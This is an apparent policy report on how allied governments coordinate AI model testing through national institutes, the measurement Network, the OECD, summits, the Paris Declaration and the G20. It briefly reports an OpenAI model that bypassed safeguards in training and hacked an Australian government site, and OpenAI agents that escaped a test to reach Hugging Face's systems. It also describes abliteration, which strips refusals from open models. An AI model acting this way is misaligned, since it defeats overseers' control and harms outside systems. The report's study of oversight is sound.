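# How allied governments work together on testing foundation models and setting policy for them

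## What allied governments coordinate on, and the institutes that do it

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The same model may draft letters for a ministry, write software for a bank and answer medical questions on a phone. Models at or near the highest capability reached so far are called frontier models. A few companies, most of them American, make frontier models, and people use their products almost everywhere.

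Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies that test advanced AI or study how to test it. This report calls them all "AI institutes", though their official names vary (safety institute, security institute, center, office). Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. This report uses "allied" loosely, since no single defence treaty covers all the Network's members.

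### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. A result on one of these is weak evidence about the other two.

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, ran cyber tests on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that lag had been six to ten months. Any such score is a lower bound, because a tester with better prompts or tools might get more out of the model.

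Behaviour is what a model tends to do when left to work. It matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press an example in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An agent books a flight and passes the test because the tester sees that the booking exists. Unless the tester also reads every step the agent took, they will miss a serious mistake made along the way.

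Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help. To test them, evaluators pose as someone seeking that help and record how often they get it and how much effort it takes. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, evaluators can't tell from the refusal whether it could have answered correctly. They therefore prefer to have two versions of the model, one without safeguards to measure its knowledge and one with safeguards to measure how well the refusals hold.

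### Why one country's test rarely suffices

The clearest reason allied governments coordinate is that a model can affect countries other than the one that built it. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI was still training the model, so Australian officials could not have tested it as customers. The article also reports that on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

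Expertise is also scattered. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, arguing that tests for national security risks need knowledge that only government institutes and the agencies around them hold. Expertise also differs between governments. A state with a weapons laboratory can write questions about pathogens or warheads that a state without one cannot, and it may not be free to share them. Testing in different languages requires expertise too, though of a more ordinary kind. A model that refuses a request in English may comply in Korean or Swahili, and it takes a fluent speaker to judge whether the answer is harmful or only clumsy.

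Developers also have reason to want coordination, because each government test takes up engineers' time and each outside team with access to an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak. If ten governments each ran a different test, both the workload and the risk would multiply. ITPro reports that Microsoft plans to share testing priorities and methods with other countries' institutes through the Network.

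However, two teams that test the same model separately can catch each other's errors, a benefit developers are less likely to mention. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST lists an American evaluation of the DeepSeek model from April 2026. An assessment of GLM-5.2 appears on the American centre's own NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre took in autumn 2026. Neither team needed the developer's permission, because anyone can download these models. Whether testing a model twice is wasteful or a useful check depends on whether the two teams' measurements can be compared.

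### Shared work, and the policy that stays at home

Allied governments coordinate on testing, standards and research. Their institutes run evaluations together or divide up the work. Standards are written agreements on how to test and report; in February 2026 the Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. Research covers the tools and science that testing relies on. Its best-known product is Inspect, AISI's free testing software. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect.

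Each state sets its own policy on what to do with the test results: which risks its society will accept, and what happens to a company whose model exceeds them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that such decisions must rest with a government accountable to Parliament, with researchers and institutes supplying the evidence.

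If the institutes all agreed that a new model gives a novice real help with a cyberattack, the European Union could use the finding to help enforce the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI. British ministers could raise it with the company. The United States would handle it under a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finalised in August 2026 but had not published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Governments that disagree sharply about regulation can therefore still work together on measurement, which is a large part of why the cooperation has survived changes of government.

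Testing is harder to separate from policy than officials suggest. Choosing what to test is political, as the British and American changes of mandate in 2025 show. Standards are even more political, because a voluntary testing standard can later become part of a law or a procurement rule. Allies working with the American centre to agree on a test method should know that it has instructions to ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards.

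### The institutes compared

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted that by May 2024 Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes, and the EU was setting up its AI Office with a mandate to evaluate frontier models. The others followed over the next year and a half. A dash in the table means a point is unconfirmed.

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Money and staff | Legal power over developers | Tests unreleased models |
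|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government decided in 2026 to disband | Roughly $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff | None to compel access | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
| US: CAISSI, known as CAISI until autumn 2026 | 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million a year | None to compel access | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
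| EU: AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | – | The AI Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | – (the powers attach to models on the EU market) |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Draws on existing public bodies | None | – |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | None | – |
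| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | – | None | – |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – | None of its own | – |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | None | – |
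| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million | None | – |
| Kenya | No separate institute when it joined the Network in November 2024 | National government | – | – | – |

The British dollar figure is inferred from a November 2026 Associated Press report that the American centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. AFP reports that the British government has pledged AISI a further £120 million. The staff figure comes from DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, which also records tests of more than 30 advanced models.

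The United States has most of the frontier developers, but its testing body's funding is closer to that of Canada's than Britain's. Funding slightly understates the American centre's capacity, because it can call on experts in other departments, some with access to classified material. Britain's lead is not secure. According to Computer Weekly, when the new government set about replacing DSIT, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent in October.

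Unlike the other bodies in the table, which rely on developers' voluntary cooperation, the AI Office belongs to a regulator. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models (the Act's term for foundation models) begin in August 2026.

### New names and new mandates

Britain was the first to change its institute, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would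 not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nonetheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the reasoning in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also kept the concern that had led to the institute's creation, that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. On this evidence, the British change removed bias from the institute's work but left its core subject matter intact.

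The American change went further. President Biden's 2023 executive order had created the US AI Safety Institute to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. He explained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long under the guise of national security and would no longer limit innovators.

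Much of CAISI's technical mandate resembles that of the British institute. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable" risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But Lutnick added tasks that the British institute does not have. CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems, check them for backdoors and foreign influence, and track the state of international competition. It was also to represent American interests abroad, particularly to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

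That last task matters to allies because the foreign governments most likely to regulate American models include the members of the Network. CAISI supplies American technical knowledge to its partners, but it also has orders to resist some of what they may want to do with the results. In February 2026, NIST wrote that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network's discussions. Joint work on cyber or biological tests fits both the British and American mandates, but joint work on discrimination, for example, falls outside both.

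In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October, the American institute, CAISI, had changed its name for the second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its published mandate is nearly word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

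Changes in who runs the centre probably matter more. The Associated Press reported that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information that three senior officials would move there outright. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others see a chance for it to gain prominence and money.

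The Associated Press also wrote that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on particular systems had stopped. But the centre still publishes advice on method. NIST's list of new items in mid-November includes its guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. Congress was asking about the results of tests on named models, which an ally would find harder to replace than this advice.

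### What the American agreements contain

The centre gets its access through agreements with individual companies. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so that most of the leading American developers had similar agreements.

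NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms, which let the centre evaluate models before their public release, continue assessing them afterwards, and do research with the companies. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed because, as noted earlier, a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model can do. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security. Testing can also take place in classified settings, where the test questions may be secret.

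By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. DSIT's figure for the British institute, more than 30, counts models rather than evaluations. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one model may go through several evaluations, and neither measures how deep the evaluations went.

Microsoft signed agreements with the American and British institutes at about the same time. The American agreement focuses on improving adversarial testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour and ways a model could be misused. The British one covers high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them, and research into how conversational systems respond to users in sensitive situations. A developer with two such agreements has an interest in the institutes asking for similar things.

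### Testing by consent

The MPs' committee observed that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop the majority of the most advanced models. The same is true for every other Network member except the United States. An institute outside the United States can see a frontier model before release only if a foreign company agrees and, in practice, the American government does not object. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI did not regain access for 17 days.

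After testing resumed, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that a country that depends on technology from elsewhere has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Voluntary cooperation has given testers models without safeguards, months of informal contact with engineers, and access to systems that the public may never see. A company that shared only what the law required would probably share less. But problems arise when the interests of companies and governments diverge. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government's assessment differs from the company's. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already argued in May 2024 that the voluntary approach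 was failing to provide proper assurance and that AISI needed statutory powers.

British governments have moved slowly towards legislation. The government earlier promised to put AISI on a statutory footing while strengthening its voluntary role (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). The committee now wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to demand independent checks and to delay or prohibit deployment (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). One reason to keep the two bodies separate is that engineers may talk more freely to a tester that cannot fine their employer.

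The British government has added an AI clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the clause's scope is disputed. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. A month later, Miller, of the company HelmGuard, described a much narrower power in *Cyber security*, which would let the government gather information after an incident in which someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent. MPs were still debating the bill in late November.

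Even under the broad version, a developer could still keep its model out of the country. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. She blames regulatory friction, though the percentages alone cannot show how much of the delay comes from rules rather than ordinary commercial choices. The EU can counter the threat of being left out with access to a market of some 450 million people, but Britain, Canada and Kenya have far less to bargain with.

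## The multilateral channels and what each can do

A country with little leverage over developers may get further as part of a group. By December 2026 it can choose from a technical network, the G7, a series of AI summits, a declaration made in Paris, the allied cyber agencies, an American-led pact on supply chains, the United Nations, and a G20 that Britain is about to chair. None of these can order a company to hand over a model. Who attends largely determines what each can do, since scientists are much better suited to settling how to run a test and heads of government to making promises.

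### The Network

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their AI institutes. The Network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Germany and Italy signed the statement but have no seats of their own, so they can take part only through the EU. Kenya is a member although it did not sign, while China and India are not members.

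The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. There they dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name, and Britain became coordinator. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the name change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably mattered too. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names, and "measurement" describes work that the American centre can do under its current orders.

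Britain has little power as coordinator. DSIT describes the job as helping to shape scientific approaches to measuring AI, and Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, said the focus would be on supporting partners. Neither statement gives Britain the authority to tell another member what to test or publish.

Members also want different things from the work. NIST wrote that American participation aims at technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Narayan, the British minister, spoke of making trust the foundation of progress. The difference rarely matters for questions like how to set up a benchmark, which most of the Network's published work has been about.

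The San Diego talks led to the list of practices and open questions that the Network published in February 2026. NIST calls the list a preliminary consensus and notes that it reflects much of the American centre's own work, including draft guidance on benchmark tests that was then out for public comment. Any institute, including a smaller one, has a good chance of seeing the others adopt its approach if it arrives with a finished draft.

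Discussions continued around the India AI Impact Summit later that month. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside another research conference, with companies and civil society groups attending. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network completed its first best practice guidance at the same time. This guidance is for outside organisations that evaluate models, and the next round will focus on agents.

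Three members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than the model alone, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when time and money are short. Papers are a sensible way for small institutes to contribute because they cost far less than testing programmes.

The Network has also run several joint tests, but it published its first guidance document twenty months after its launch, a period Lord Tarassenko reckons spans five generations of frontier models. That pace is tolerable for guidance on testing methods, since a sound method can remain useful for models developed after it was written. But it makes the Network poorly suited to problems that need an answer within a week. Agreements among the institutes also don't bind ministers or companies.

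### The G7 and the OECD's reporting framework

G7 leaders took up advanced AI in May 2023 at their Hiroshima summit, under Japan's presidency. That October, the resulting Hiroshima process produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

The code lists eleven actions for developers. They should look for risks and reduce them before release, and watch for misuse and incidents afterwards. They should also publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents with governments and other companies, protect their models against theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The remaining actions cover internal governance, safety research, work on global problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the handling of training data.

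Outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was following the code, so the G7 turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework. A developer that wants to take part fills in an online questionnaire with seven sections:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks
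- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it does
- what it does for wider human interests

The OECD then posts the answers on a public website, and the company can update them each year.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese companies. They answered questions about themselves, and their reports mostly describe procedures in prose. A reader can learn that a company uses outside testers, or who inside it approves a release, but not how a particular model scored on a particular test.

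That makes the framework weak evidence about any one model. Its strength is that an American frontier developer and a Japanese telecoms company answer the same questions in public, without either country having to pass a new law. An official who wants to know whether a supplier has an incident procedure at all could reasonably start there.

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the leaders met at Evian in June. The Paris Declaration of that November lists the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the work it builds on but attaches no commitment to it. The G7 includes the United States but not China, and it is small enough to agree on a text fairly quickly. But it has no permanent secretariat, so another body has to do the follow-up work after a summit, as the OECD did for the Hiroshima code.

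### The AI summits

Britain began the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious harm and promised cooperation on research. In a smaller session that China did not join, like-minded governments and the leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing models before and after release. Since then, allies have generally kept practical testing among themselves, while broad declarations have remained open to rivals.

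Companies promised more at the Seoul summit of May 2024 than at any other. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and later signatories brought the total to twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies also promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in their risk assessments.

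Google, Meta and xAI signed the commitments, as did Zhipu, the Chinese maker of the GLM models. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, so two companies could build equally dangerous models and only one would have to stop.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, showed how much the series depends on its host and on the politics of the time. France called it the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and public benefit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, while China signed it. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, again leaving out the word "safety", which had been in the title of the Bletchley summit.

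Summits are useful mainly as deadlines. Ministers and chief executives don't like to arrive with nothing to announce, which is how the Seoul commitments came about and how the Paris summit became the due date for the companies' frameworks. But each host sets its own agenda, and no standing body checks whether participants kept their promises.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace, which about fifty people joined by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft among them. The meeting produced a text separate from the 2025 summit statement. France calls this text the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the Dutch government publishes it as the Paris Declaration.

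The preamble traces the text to the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting, a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that leaders from more than twenty countries had issued that call on 21 September, asking for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. It described France as a non-signatory, but France cited the call in its own declaration seven weeks later.

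In the first of the three commitments, policymakers, researchers and developers promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards, tools and methods. The signatories give priority to dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control.

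The signatories also "recognize the role" that the Network and other existing networks can play in making evaluation methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. They endorse this role without attaching any money, task or deadline. They could hardly have given the Network orders anyway, because most of its members did not sign.

The same commitment contains the declaration's most concrete promise. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The declaration does not define "non-sensitive". It also does not name anyone to run the repository, so the repository's future depends largely on whether a signatory takes on that job.

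The second commitment is about responsibility. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. In a country without such standards, signatories have nothing to comply with yet. Policymakers also accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

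Under this heading, developers themselves commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Because of these qualifiers, a company that gives outsiders little access today could argue that it already complies.

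The promise on shutting models down is firmer. Developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or stop a model within their control, "including during training and internal use", which would cover a case like the Australian hack. Because the promise applies only to models "within their control", it doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, which the developer can't switch off.

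The signatories chose milder verbs for open-weight models. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, a technique that edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety. The companies that signed include Mistral AI, which releases open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them for others, so a stronger clause would probably have had fewer signatories. Developers also recognise that they need continuous risk management, monitoring for new capabilities, rigorous internal testing, and reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

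The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning. Signatories call rapid alert systems essential and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. They see value in classifying incidents consistently and in telling each other promptly about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other early signs of serious harm. They agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but do not commit to creating one. Governments' one definite promise here is to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks.

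The text has no timetable and no penalties, and a French safety group has already said that it lacks teeth.

#### Who signed

The first official list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Most press reports repeated this list. The Canadian page carries a note that the declaration remains open and that the list is being updated.

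The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which went online the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine. It is the latest official list and the best one to rely on, but it may be wrong. The nine states are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the attendance that Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* attributes to the Élysée. Either the three remaining participants signed within a day, which is quite plausible, or someone at the ministry used the attendance list.

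The company lists differ too. Nine companies appear on both: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is only on the Canadian list, and neither government gives a reason. The Canadian page also lists four civil society supporters: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

The wording differs slightly between versions. The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management among the areas that need urgent results. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The word appears in the preamble, and no later commitment puts it into effect.

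US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc reported. Al Bayan reports that the UN and the OECD sent representatives but the EU had no official one. The EU has the strongest legal powers over developers of any Network member. Even on the Dutch list, only four of the Network's ten members signed: Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

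Countries could sign without agreeing about regulation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, backed more exchange between countries on assessing risk and pointed to the expertise of Japan's own institute. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. This is consistent with the text, which lets each national authority set or recognise its own standards.

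### Cyber agencies and supply chains

National cyber agencies were cooperating long before any AI institute existed, and they now work together on AI too. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidelines for building AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. In April 2024 the agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published advice for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else.

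This guidance explains how to protect an AI system from attackers, for example by guarding the model's parameters and checking the software around it. It doesn't help a government determine whether a model could carry out an attack itself. The agencies' advantages are reach and speed. They already share reports of threats and software flaws, know the people who run power grids and hospitals, and can issue advice without a summit. New Zealand is a full partner in this work, though it isn't a member of the Network.

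The American-led Pax Silica initiative covers the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI, including energy, transport and digital platforms. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed its San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The signatories aim to protect this technology and infrastructure and to reduce their dependence on any one supplier. They also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

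The declaration's reported terms do not cover model testing, but it shows which agreements the United States is willing to sign. The United States stayed out of the Paris text and led this one within a week. Japan and Britain are the only countries on both lists of signatories. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the American text the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anews. If Pax Silica's working group on security ever takes up model testing, the group will include India and two Gulf states but not Canada or France.

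### The United Nations

The UN is the only channel in which every country has a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The panel has no laboratory for testing models, but it can publicly state what the evidence shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. The panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control over AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

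The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build political support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN provides a forum for coordination, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce rules, and independent evaluators check compliance. Governments have not yet settled who gets which power. Finlay (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

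The UN may be the only place where a country without its own institute can object to a method that the Network's members have chosen, but it is a bad place to draft one. The Security Council could in theory impose a duty on every state, but the United States and China each hold a veto.

### Britain's turn at the G20

The G20's members are nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. They include the United States, China and most members of the Network, but not Kenya or Singapore. Britain takes over the presidency from the United States at the Miami summit in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates of Britain's summit in Manchester as 27–28 November 2027.

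On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that he wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for it. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

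Three of the four restate what the Paris signatories had accepted three weeks earlier. A compact would mainly add the names of the countries that stayed away, so their attitude is the central question. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on preventing loss of control over AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.

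The American position is discouraging. In September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) presented Burnham's plan alongside President Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The growing division between the United States and China, described in Brookings' July briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), doesn't help either.

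Some British insiders are therefore considering a smaller group. The Greek outlet Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that one senior figure told Politico Britain must assemble something like a "coalition of the willing", and that another said success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. The phrase comes from the group of countries supporting Ukraine, which has worked on a post-war security plan for almost two years and has not yet produced one.

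The choice between the two approaches depends on the compact's purpose. If it is meant to restrain the development of frontier models, a deal without the United States and China would miss most of the companies that build them. If it is meant to get more countries to test models the same way and report incidents to each other, the middle powers could do much of that by themselves, but they already have the Paris Declaration for that.

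Britain may have the best chance of American agreement if it asks for little that is new. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Neither step requires the kind of oversight body that Washington opposes. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) also says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements, and that it wants to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

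Time is the other difficulty. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit before acting, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Yet Britain is expected to offer little of substance in Miami and then hold a year of private talks, according to an Enikos report relaying Politico. Because G20 leaders decide by consensus, a single member can then hold up the final text.

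### Matching the task to the channel

Officials can use several of these channels at once, and usually have to. The table gives the one to try first for each task.

| Task | Channel to try first | Reason | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a technical method | The Network | The people who run the tests do the drafting | Slow, and no member has to adopt the result |
| Run one test in several countries | The Network | It has done so before | Depends on each institute's staff and access |
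| Find out how a developer manages risk | OECD reporting framework | Public answers to the same questions | Companies describe themselves, and many don't take part |
| Get a promise from developers | An AI summit, or the Paris Declaration | Chief executives attend and want something to announce | The companies decide what counts as keeping it |
| Make a political commitment with willing governments | Paris Declaration | The text exists and is open to new signatures | No United States or China |
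| Make a political commitment that includes the United States and China | G20 | Both are members | Either can block it |
| Send an urgent warning | Cyber agencies | They already exchange alerts and can reach the operators at risk | They may know little about the model itself |
| Protect chips, energy and other supplies | Pax Silica | The United States leads it | No reported role in testing models |
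| Give countries without an institute a say | UN Global Dialogue | Every state can attend | Produces discussion rather than tests or rules |
| See a model before its release | None of these; go to the developer or its home government | Companies grant access one government at a time | The company can refuse |

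## Choosing the members and how binding to make the commitments

After picking a channel, an organiser must decide whom to include and how firmly to commit them. France ran into both problems in the G7. In September and October 2026, its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the other members to set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States would not join the other six in a statement and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). An unnamed White House official called the plan vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France intends to reopen the talks in December.

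Yet in late September the United States had agreed with China to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The subject was much the same. The difference was probably in the form, because a channel between two governments needs no new staff and gives no third country a say.

### A small group of close allies

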